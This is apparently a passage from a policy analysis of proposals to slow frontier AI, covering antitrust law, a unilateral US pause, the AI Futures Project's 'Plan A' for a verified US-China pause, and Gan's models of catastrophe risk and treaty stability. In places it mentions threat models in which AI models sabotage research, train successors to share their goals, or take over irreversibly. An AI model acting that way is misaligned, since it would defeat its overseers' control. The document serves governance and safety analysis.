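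### Does a joint slowdown protect the leaders?

Gan's model can't show who would gain from a common rule, because its companies are identical, no newcomer can enter and no foreign rival exists. Each company has a one-in-three chance of the prize whether it races or coordinates. Outside the model, many people suspect that the leaders want a slowdown because they are ahead.

Berkowitz reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote on the day of Amodei's essay that it made the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Karpf (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argues that Anthropic had too much at stake to set the pace for everyone else, because it was winning the race and preparing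 to sell shares to the public.

Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not require "sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that stopped improving its models would keep its customers, its chips and any unreleased models, which it could sell later while competitors were still held back. In Gan's scenario, moving from the race to the common rule would also roughly double the share of computing power that goes to customers.

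Whether newcomers could catch up with the leaders depends on what the rule limits. The 2023 letter's cap at GPT-4 would have let them. Under an equal limit on the rate of improvement, a newcomer that starts six months behind stays at least that far behind for as long as the rule lasts. Amodei's September essay proposes limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". If these limits applied equally to everyone, they would be the version most favorable to the leading companies.

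A limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on research also favors the leaders, though less obviously. Suppose an incumbent has ten units of computing power and a newcomer has one, and both may spend only 5% on capability research. The incumbent then has 0.5 units for research and the newcomer has 0.05. If the rule exempted small companies, the newcomer could spend 90% of its computing power on research, or 0.9 units, nearly twice as much as the incumbent. A government that wanted to slow the frontier without protecting the leaders could therefore exempt small developers until they approached the frontier. But the exemption could bring more companies into the race, and Gan's results suggest that this would make catastrophe more likely. At the racing pace, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four.

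The speed limit on recursive self-improvement in Amodei's November proposal could instead favor followers. It would bind the leading companies first, because their AI does the most research. A follower with weaker assistants might not reach the limit for some time.

The companies' finances also weaken the charge, at least in its simplest form. Anthropic made agreements for computing capacity worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. That is about eight years of revenue at $65 billion a year, an annualized rate Anthropic had recently passed. Many of the payments stretch years ahead, and investors expect revenue to keep growing. But Anthropic would still owe the payments if a pause sent customers to cheaper models. A newcomer that rented chips only as needed could cope more easily.

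Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors who have bet on speed will not let the companies slow down. If so, a strict pause might hurt incumbents even if it kept rivals behind them. But large debts also give a company a reason to want protection from competitors. Both pressures fit the companies' proposal for a slowdown that would let their revenue keep growing and would also apply to their rivals.

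Some of the evidence doesn't fit a plan to shut out competitors. The July statement's signers include employees of Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Thinking Machines Lab, none of which is a leading company, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). In November, Amodei also opposed letting companies use compliance with a new federal law as a shield against lawsuits, and wanted states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions. Neither position makes things easier for Anthropic, although a large company can usually handle lawsuits and differing state laws better than a small one.

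A slowdown can protect incumbents whether or not they intend it to. An equal speed limit or an equal research share would protect them from American newcomers, but not from developers abroad, including the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, unless those developers' governments imposed the same rule.

### When a joint pause breaks the law

The leading companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", without considering whether the particular agreement did any good. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output.

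A joint pause looks much like a restriction of output, because competitors would agree to develop and sell less than they otherwise would. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) analyzes four versions of a pause that other researchers had proposed, and the legal risk varies greatly among them.

- In a voluntary pause, each company decides for itself. This raises little concern, because the offense requires an agreement and courts do not treat similar behavior alone as one.
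- In a pausing agreement, companies sign a contract to stop when a model fails a safety test. Courts would be likely to see this as a restriction of output and could condemn it without weighing its benefits.
- With a mutual auditor, each company signs a separate contract with the same outside evaluator and promises to stop if any company's model fails. One company's failure would still halt its competitors, so the risk remains. The companies could at least argue that an independent auditor with objective tests deserves the more lenient standard.
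- With a legal requirement, the government orders the pause. Companies that obey do not violate antitrust law.

The argument for leniency in the third case relies on a comparison with sports. The Supreme Court has accepted that teams must agree on some rules, such as the number of players, or there would be no game to sell. AI companies would have to show that their agreement was similarly necessary. That is harder because they already sell their products without one. Even under the rule of reason, courts might give little weight to a lower risk of catastrophe, since they look for benefits to competition.

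OpenAI's charter promises that if another careful project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead notes that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. Assisting the other project, however, would presumably require that project's consent, which could turn a unilateral decision into an agreement.

Private parties can also bring antitrust cases, so a friendly administration can't remove the risk just by declining to sue. Eight days after Amodei's essay, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. The plaintiffs say the agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their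 complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

The plaintiffs will need to prove that the companies made an agreement. Praise for the same essay from several chief executives is weak evidence of one, and Altman's remark could equally mean that OpenAI planned to slow down on its own. But the case shows why lawyers might advise companies against even discussing a shared limit. Gan cites a law firm's warning that the regular meetings on safety standards planned under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns, although the Accord doesn't restrict anyone's output.

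AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a "ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether companies need special protection or whether existing law can already recognize genuine safety cooperation. Existing law probably can do so for shared tests and incident reports, but a shared limit on how fast companies may improve their products is much closer to what antitrust law was written to prevent.

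An exemption and a legal requirement would both make a joint slowdown lawful. An exemption would let the companies write the limit to suit themselves, and companies that had not signed would remain free to race. With a legal requirement, the government would write the limit and could apply it to every company in the country, exempt small newcomers and punish cheating. The companies would still lobby over the details, and Anthropic has already proposed some. Gan's model gives a second reason to prefer a requirement. An exemption alone would leave companies with an incentive to race, because the first to break the pledge would still gain.

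## A pause by the United States alone

The US government wouldn't need to grant an antitrust exemption to order every American AI company to slow down, but it can't order companies in China to do the same. Two proposals from 2026 would have it act anyway. In August the AI Futures Project published several rules meant to slow American companies for as long as their lead over China allowed. In September two members of Congress introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would stop advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, regardless of how far China had advanced.

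### Four domestic rules

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could slow the frontier today with almost no preparation. It describes four ways to do so:

1. A halt. Companies use all their computing power to serve customers, until the government has a rule under which training can resume.
2. Minimum shares. Companies give at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research. They must publish the code and results of the safety research, so a company that used this share to improve its models would be handing its discoveries to competitors. Companies may not train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since a customer could otherwise do their research for them.
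3. An age limit. Companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.
4. A risk cap. Outside assessors estimate the chance that a company's work will cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government sets a maximum, such as 1% a month.

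The group would start with the halt, move to either the minimum shares or the age limit, and eventually adopt the risk cap. It prefers the cap because a cap rewards safety directly. A company could earn permission to go faster by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model it found misbehaving.

The cap on estimated risk is also the easiest rule to abuse. Risk estimates are matters of judgment, so a hostile government could pressure assessors to punish one company, and nobody could prove the assessors were biased. Under such a government, the companies with the best political connections would gain most. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse because it applies to all the leading companies alike and an auditor can check it.

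The group illustrates the cap with an example that Gan later used for competing companies. In the example, an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the cap, the chance falls to around 40% and the United States stays ahead of China.

The example assumes three leading companies and an average risk of roughly 1% a month. If each company ran that risk, their combined risk would reach 40% after 17 months, which is no longer than the period would last at full speed. A cap that extended the period by a year without raising that total would have to average nearer 0.6% a month for each company.

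The group is confident that strong restrictions should begin once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that moment range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start strong restrictions now, but all favor trying moderate ones.

### The bill in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a stricter pause with no fixed end. Their legislation would halt advanced development until a federal regulator had established safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The regulator would be a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit plans to it before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’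 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

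*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill's definitions may cover AI that companies already sell. The bill would ban systems with "precursor" traits, which include deceiving people, modifying their own functions and helping to design weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If a court agreed, American companies could lose their current products as well as their next ones. Customers abroad could switch to Chinese open models, which American law cannot withdraw from use. This would help China's developers much more than a halt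 to training alone.

Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 letter, also opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he writes that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but that a permanent ban by one country is excessive.

Before development could resume, a new department would have to hire experts, write rules and set up reviews, which could easily take more than a year. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could stop for only about a year before China caught up.

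### How long China would need

The group's estimate of a year is longer than China's lag of four to eight months because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan expresses this in an equation for the follower's speed:

speed = *a* × *e*^(*γt*) × *p* + *δ* × (*F* − *B*)

*F* is the leader's capability and *B* is the follower's, both on Gan's scale multiplied by 100. On this scale, 0 is capability at the start of the takeoff period and 100 is that of the superhuman AI at its end.

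The first half of the equation is the follower's own research, which starts at speed *a*. The term *e*^(*γt*) is the growth in the follower's research capacity, which doubles every year as it gets more chips. The term *p* is the help researchers get from AI models, and it grows tenfold between 0 and 100.

The second half is diffusion, in which the follower closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month by copying the leader. Diffusion therefore slows as the gap narrows and stops when the two are level.

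In Gan's main case, the leader halts at 0 with the follower 5.8 points behind, and *δ* is 10.6%. The follower initially gains about 0.62 points a month from diffusion and 0.14 from its own research, so diffusion supplies 81% of its progress. After six months the gap is 2.3 points, and diffusion and research contribute about equally. After 12 months the follower draws level. It is then advancing by 0.32 points a month, all from its own research, which is less than half its initial rate.

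The follower closes three-fifths of the gap in the first six months. American companies could therefore lose customers to Chinese models well before China overtook them, because many buyers would accept a slightly weaker model at a much lower price.

Gan's model isn't independent evidence for the one-year estimate, because Gan chose the amount of diffusion to fit it. If China does more of its own research than that amount implies, it would catch up sooner. The table keeps the six-month lag and varies how the follower makes progress. The last column, calculated from Gan's equation, shows how long the follower would take to reach 100 if the leader never restarted. At full speed, the leader would have reached 100 in 18 months.

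| Initial progress from diffusion | Speed of own research, compared with the leader's | Months to catch up | Months to reach 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 48 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 37 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 31 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 | 24 |
| 0%, with equal computing power | 100% | 4.4 | 20 |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. The leader took longer to make the same progress because it had fewer chips at the time than the follower has now.

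China's computing deficit roughly indicates which row applies. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5's training run used 16 times as much computing power as Kimi K2 Thinking's, and Grok 4's used about 120 times as much. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a 16-fold deficit would leave China's own research at 25% of the American speed, close to the second row. A 120-fold deficit would leave it at 9%, and China would need more than a year to catch up.

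Those estimates leave out experiments, and Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently. The estimates make nine months to somewhat over a year look plausible, but they can't narrow the range further.

An American slowdown could last longer than a halt, and staying ahead would take little research. In Gan's main case, a leader that gives 0.86% of its computing power to capability research keeps its lead indefinitely. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares leave 5% for this research, well above that level. A foreign rival would overtake Gan's three competing companies after about 13.6 months if they kept to the 0.06% limit that suited them when they had no foreign rival.

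### Would China slow down too?

*America First*, an essay from the time of Kimi K3's release, points out a tension in the case against acting alone. People who warn that China would overtake a paused America sometimes also say that Chinese companies advance by copying American models. If Chinese companies do advance this way, slowing American companies might slow the whole world without a treaty. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

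In Gan's main case, an American halt cuts the speed of China's AI progress by more than half in the first year. According to the calculation behind the table, China takes about two years to return to its original speed, as it gains chips and better AI assistants. If the United States never restarted, superhuman AI would arrive after four years instead of 18 months. But if China had equal computing power and copied nothing, an American halt would delay superhuman AI by only two months.

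Nobody has measured where China falls between these cases, and the recent evidence from Z.ai partly supports both. *America First* describes its argument as speculation and calls for a measure of how much of each foreign release depends on American models.

The essay also includes a scenario in which American companies slow their public releases but keep improving their internal models. That would deprive Chinese developers of material and preserve the American lead, but it wouldn't be a pause.

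China might also choose to slow down. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would keep going and win the race "complete BS". The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American example because it also wants AI to be safe, but doesn't count on it. If the United States paused on the assumption that China would follow, it would risk losing its lead.

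### Objections to going first

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, rejects any moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes him as saying that companies can regulate themselves and should slow down if they want to. Two days earlier, he had urged Congress to resist an "emergency moratorium", according to Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026). Casar objects to self-regulation because no other industry works that way. A stronger objection is that each of the racing companies Gan describes would lose by slowing down alone.

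Dario Amodei wants AI development to slow but opposes an American pause without China. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that in December he called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but said "we should try". Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that he would support only a freeze that others could verify. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses new models to help build their successors. The AI Futures Project's similar age limit would be nine months, about 20 times as long.

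Other critics worry about open models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's September plan would make both harder for the United States. China already leads in open models, and requiring someone to stay in control of every model would make American open models harder to publish. Brookings has also warned about American rules that penalize open models.

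This objection applies to some domestic pauses more than others. The AI Futures Project's rules target frontier companies and would leave smaller American developers free to publish. The Sanders-Casar bill could stop a small developer too, if its model had one of the banned traits.

The AI Futures Project replies to Johnson that the United States can speed up again if China is about to overtake it. Gan's model gives this reply some support. If the leader halts for 36 months, the follower passes it after 12, but the leader still reaches 100 first, in month 39.6. This is because the leader has three years' worth of extra chips when it restarts, and the follower's own research is slow.

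That result holds only if the follower depends heavily on copying. A follower with equal computing power would finish after about 20 months, while the leader was still waiting. The result also assumes that American companies keep buying chips at the same rate throughout the halt. Even a temporary lead could do lasting harm if China used it for military purposes before the United States caught up.

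Restarting on time would also be difficult. If officials needed two months to confirm that China was close and companies needed two more to restart their research, a 12-month window would allow a halt of only eight months. The AI Futures Project's rules allow a quick reversal, but under the Sanders-Casar bill, Congress would have to repeal a permanent ban before companies could build superintelligence to keep up with China.

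### When American caution raises global risk

A second program can cause a catastrophe even if it never takes the lead. In Gan's scenario, the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80%, compared with 75% for the leader alone. The table shows the results when the leader follows versions of the AI Futures Project's rules and the follower continues at full speed.

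| American rule | Global risk | Part caused by the follower | Global risk if both programs continue to the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month halt, freed chips go to safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month halt, all chips go to customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Age limit on models used for AI research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
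| Monthly risk cap | 97% | 47% | 99% |

The age limit and the risk cap lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 68% and 65%, respectively, when it has no rival. If there is a rival, both make the world less safe than an unrestricted race would, because they slow the leader most near the end, when models are most capable and dangerous. The follower then has time to catch up, and the world has two highly dangerous programs, one of which has done much less safety research. The minimum shares spread the delay over the whole period, so the follower gets less time at the most dangerous levels.

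The AI Futures Project wants to slow down late because more capable AI assistants can do more useful safety research and mistakes do more harm at that stage. This makes sense for a country with no close rival, but if there is one, the slowdown also gives it time to reach dangerous capabilities.

Gan's risk cap is cruder than the group's because it holds the leader's monthly danger below a fixed limit, while the group would relax the limit if China accelerated. Gan also leaves out some of the safer designs and internal controls that a cap is supposed to encourage. The 97% figure is therefore a reason to worry about a rigid cap, and a flexible one should do better. But relaxing the cap whenever China sped up would also reduce protection against the dangers of the leader's own models.

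The benefit of a halt depends heavily on how companies use the computing power it frees. In Gan's model, moving that power into safety research for a year makes later AI models about nine times less dangerous. The AI Futures Project's simplest halt gives all of it to customers instead, because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A government that used this rule could enforce the pause, but would lose most of the benefit of the extra time.

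All the reductions depend on the AI Futures Project's judgment about how much safety research helps, because Gan set the productivity of that research to reproduce the 40% in the group's example. The first column of risks also assumes that the danger ends everywhere when either country reaches 100, for example because the winner stops the other's program. If both programs continue to the end, a unilateral pause could make American AI much safer, but even the best halt lowers the overall risk only from 99% to 94%.

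### Using the time to secure the models

American companies are far from secure against foreign governments' spies, according to the AI Futures Project. If the companies race to superhuman AI with their current defenses, China could steal it soon after they build it. Pausing while they improve security might therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it builds superhuman AI, even if the lead shrinks at first.

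Gan's equation supports part of this argument. Halving diffusion lengthens catch-up time only from 12 months to 14.9, because the follower still has its own research and relies on it more as the gap closes. With a 12-month halt, global risk falls from 29% to 25%. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for 15.2 months, the risk falls to 18%.

The benefit of better security could be larger than this, because the equation treats diffusion as a steady flow, while a thief who copied a leading model's weights could close the gap overnight. But security only helps prevent theft, and Chinese developers could still learn from the outputs of commercially available models.

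Restricting the follower's chips has a similar effect. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by 25% lengthens catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months.

Amodei prefers a global slowdown to a unilateral pause and, according to Reuters, considers it more realistic than a global pause. Under this approach, democracies would tighten security and export controls to hold China back, and Beijing would rein in its own developers because AI threatens the Communist Party. The tighter security and export controls would also make an American pause safer. But in Gan's model no single measure adds more than about three months, so the United States could pause for little more than a year before China caught up, unless China stopped too.

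## A verified pause between the United States and China

If China also paused, the United States could pause for much longer without losing its lead. China's participation would add little safety in the first year. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 27% after a 12-month joint pause with safety research, against 29% after the same pause by the United States alone. Longer joint pauses reduce the risk further, to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. But if the second program also runs to the end, instead of stopping when the first one finishes, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

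The most detailed proposal for a joint pause is "Plan A", a year-by-year scenario starting in July 2026 that AI Futures Project announced in *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to slow AI development together. They stop it in 2035, when AI is as good as the top human experts in every field, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen wants to spread the transition over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

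The group recommends Plan A but doesn't predict it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. He thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if governments carried it out. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection comes from people who don't expect superintelligence soon and see no reason to make sacrifices for a slowdown.

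### How Plan A would work

The two governments would first declare all their AI chips and stop new training runs while they negotiate. New chips are fairly easy to track because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Both countries would send inspectors to those factories, which could ship only to licensed customers. Most existing chips sit in data centers too large to hide, and governments could trace many of the others through sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5% of them.

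The chips would then go to licensed data centers that the other country's auditors could enter. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, the first installations would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

Plan A assumes that each country will cheat as much as it can, so it allows for a secret project running on the missing 1.5%. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Because the project could eventually get there, the pause can't safely last forever.

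Once the monitoring works, training resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Data centers that train models publish live logs of their activity, including model designs and training methods, while those that serve customers stay private. If a company tries something dangerous, its competitors and foreign governments can see it and object, though only its own government can order it to stop.

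During the pause, companies can run more copies of their existing models, and vast numbers of them work on alignment. If they haven't solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue.

### Who would lose position

The leading American companies would lose the most, because they would have to publish the training methods that keep them ahead. Under Plan A, a newcomer could read those methods and catch up at the ceiling, whereas an equal speed limit would keep it behind. Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity that many companies in many countries sell. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the group as expecting "strong opposition" from the leading companies.

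Developers of open-weight models would get the leading companies' methods for free but would have to stop publishing the weights of their best models. The group wants frontier weights kept private because a secret project could use them and criminals could remove their safeguards. Moonshot and Alibaba would have to sell access to their strongest models, much as OpenAI does now. Businesses that run open models on their own machines would lose some independence, since they could get the best models only from a company that could end their access.

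Publishing research could also help people outside the agreement. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter predicted that open research would uncover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to make sharing it a crime. Another pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would still know the method, and that either could use it in secret. Secrecy would therefore keep the method from small groups, but the two governments would still be strongly tempted to cheat.

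Among countries, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo says it would keep its lead in computing power, which is true, but the lead would be much smaller. Tom Davidson gives the scenario's figures in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*:

| | Share of computing power before the deal | Share in 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
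| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

The United States would go from having ten times as much computing power as China to less than twice as much. Other countries would gain more than China would.

These shares would matter a great deal during the pause because, if everyone has equally capable AI, the country with more chips can run more copies of it and grow faster. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year and a Chinese one growing 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown nine times as much, and China might feel as threatened as if it had lost the race for capability. In Plan A, governments therefore limit economic growth to about one doubling a year and confine the fastest growth to zones that all of them can inspect.

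### The threat to destroy chips

If the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more chips than before the pause. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

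Plan A would make the new chips easy to destroy. Each country's chips would stop working unless the other country regularly sent a code. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, so that each could seize its rival's data centers without bombing the rival's home territory. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose the new chips and return to roughly the computing power they had before.

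Some people doubt that the host countries would agree. Mowshowitz quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if the reason is that Canada is a "soft target" for the United States. Kokotajlo thinks other countries would volunteer because hosting the chips would bring them money and bargaining power.

Davidson mainly doubts whether a government would carry out a threat to destroy a cheater's data centers. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects its rival to strike back. Here, a country that punished a cheater would expect to lose its own data centers in return, so the fear of retaliation would protect the cheater. The punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild, so the damage would be enormous. Even then, the cheater might already have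 copied its new model to a safe place.

China would have an additional reason not to cheat. Each country would keep some older chips in storage, in the same proportions as before the deal. After the destruction, China would have about a tenth of America's computing power instead of more than half. The threat should therefore deter Chinese cheating better than American cheating.

Kokotajlo wants destruction to be expensive so that governments don't threaten it in every trade dispute. He thinks a government would still carry it out if the alternative were losing control of its own future. He concedes that governments might not act if a rival plausibly claimed to have made superintelligence safe. He thinks this would still be less dangerous than today's race, because outsiders would have had years to examine the evidence.

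Davidson leans toward starting with the opposite arrangement, which would ban new data centers and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. A cheater would then have to build its hardware before it could race at full speed. But better algorithms could leak to secret projects, and the resulting AI might be harder to understand. A ban on new chips would also preserve something like the ten-to-one American advantage, so China would have less reason to accept it.

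### How long an agreement could last

Gan studies a simpler agreement, in which two countries stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. Each country can secretly break the agreement, and each pays for monitoring to catch the other.

In Gan's example, a country values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4. Its payoff is the sum of the values it places on survival and on its share of control, multiplied by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus its costs.

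| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Costs | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It advances while the other waits | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

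Monitoring can change this. If a country discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own research, and both end up in the race. A cheater then gets 1.0 if its rival catches it and 3.2 if not. Once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, a cheater can expect no more than the 2.5 it would get by complying.

The countries must also be willing to pay for that much monitoring. Each gains 1.5 more from pausing than from racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, spending 1.5 buys a 32% chance of finding the breakout only if the monitors have at least 6.89 months to look.

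At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up. That time shrinks as both countries add chips, even though the capability gap stays the same.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up (months) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
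| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, and both countries would rather race. Other assumptions move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
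| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk from a 36-month joint pause by about a third. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the game, and the countries then need only 5.44 months of warning. With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8, by which time the pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

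Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts. In the example, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make a country indifferent between cheating and complying, but a country that cheated would still escape discovery 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for.

The game also assumes that a follower gains all the control by overtaking the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule, so a cheater would need to do something decisive with its temporary lead. The leader could also cheat, and Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond. If that response time also shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement may last only until month 12.4.

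The threat to restart can also fail. In Gan's main scenario, racing from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat wouldn't deter anyone. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. If the initial risk is only 28%, the threat works immediately, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only 0.1 months. This weakens the hope that fear of AI will hold a deal together, because in this model both too much fear and too little make the deal harder to sustain.

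### Gan's limit and Plan A's five years

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. But computing power grows about ninefold by month 18.9 in Gan's example, while Davidson says it grows by only about 26% to 100% a year in Plan A from 2034 to 2040. Ninefold growth would take between three and nine and a half years at those rates, so slower growth in chips could make Gan's limit compatible with a five-year pause.

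Plan A's higher capability level works against this. Gan has countries stop when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A has them stop when AI matches top human experts. In the scenario's default path, which has no deal, superintelligence comes only two months after that level. The countries would also be nearly equal by then, so a cheater could get ahead at once. Gan finds that, with the monitoring costs he uses, an agreement between equals can't start if a six-month lead is decisive.

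Plan A would therefore need much faster monitoring than the countries in Gan's analysis choose. If training logs were published, outsiders might notice a forbidden training run at a declared data center within hours or days. The logs wouldn't help if a government tampered with the monitoring equipment, and Davidson worries that a country with millions of expert-level AIs could find a way to do this. By 2040, when an intelligence explosion might take less than a day, even a short delay in detection could be too long. At that stage, limiting the number of chips would help more than any improvement in inspections, because it would give inspectors and governments more time.

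### Would China accept second place?

A pause like Gan's keeps the leader ahead for as long as it lasts. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will never agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

Gan's game supports the first half of their argument. Suppose both countries expect the United States to end up with 60% of the control after a race, and the pause preserves that split. China then has less to gain from pausing and more to gain from cheating, and the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. If the agreement promised an equal split instead, it would last about 17 months under Gan's equations. The United States would gain less from an equal split than from an agreement that preserved its lead,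 but still more than from racing. So an American concession could be worth making even for a government that cares only about American interests.

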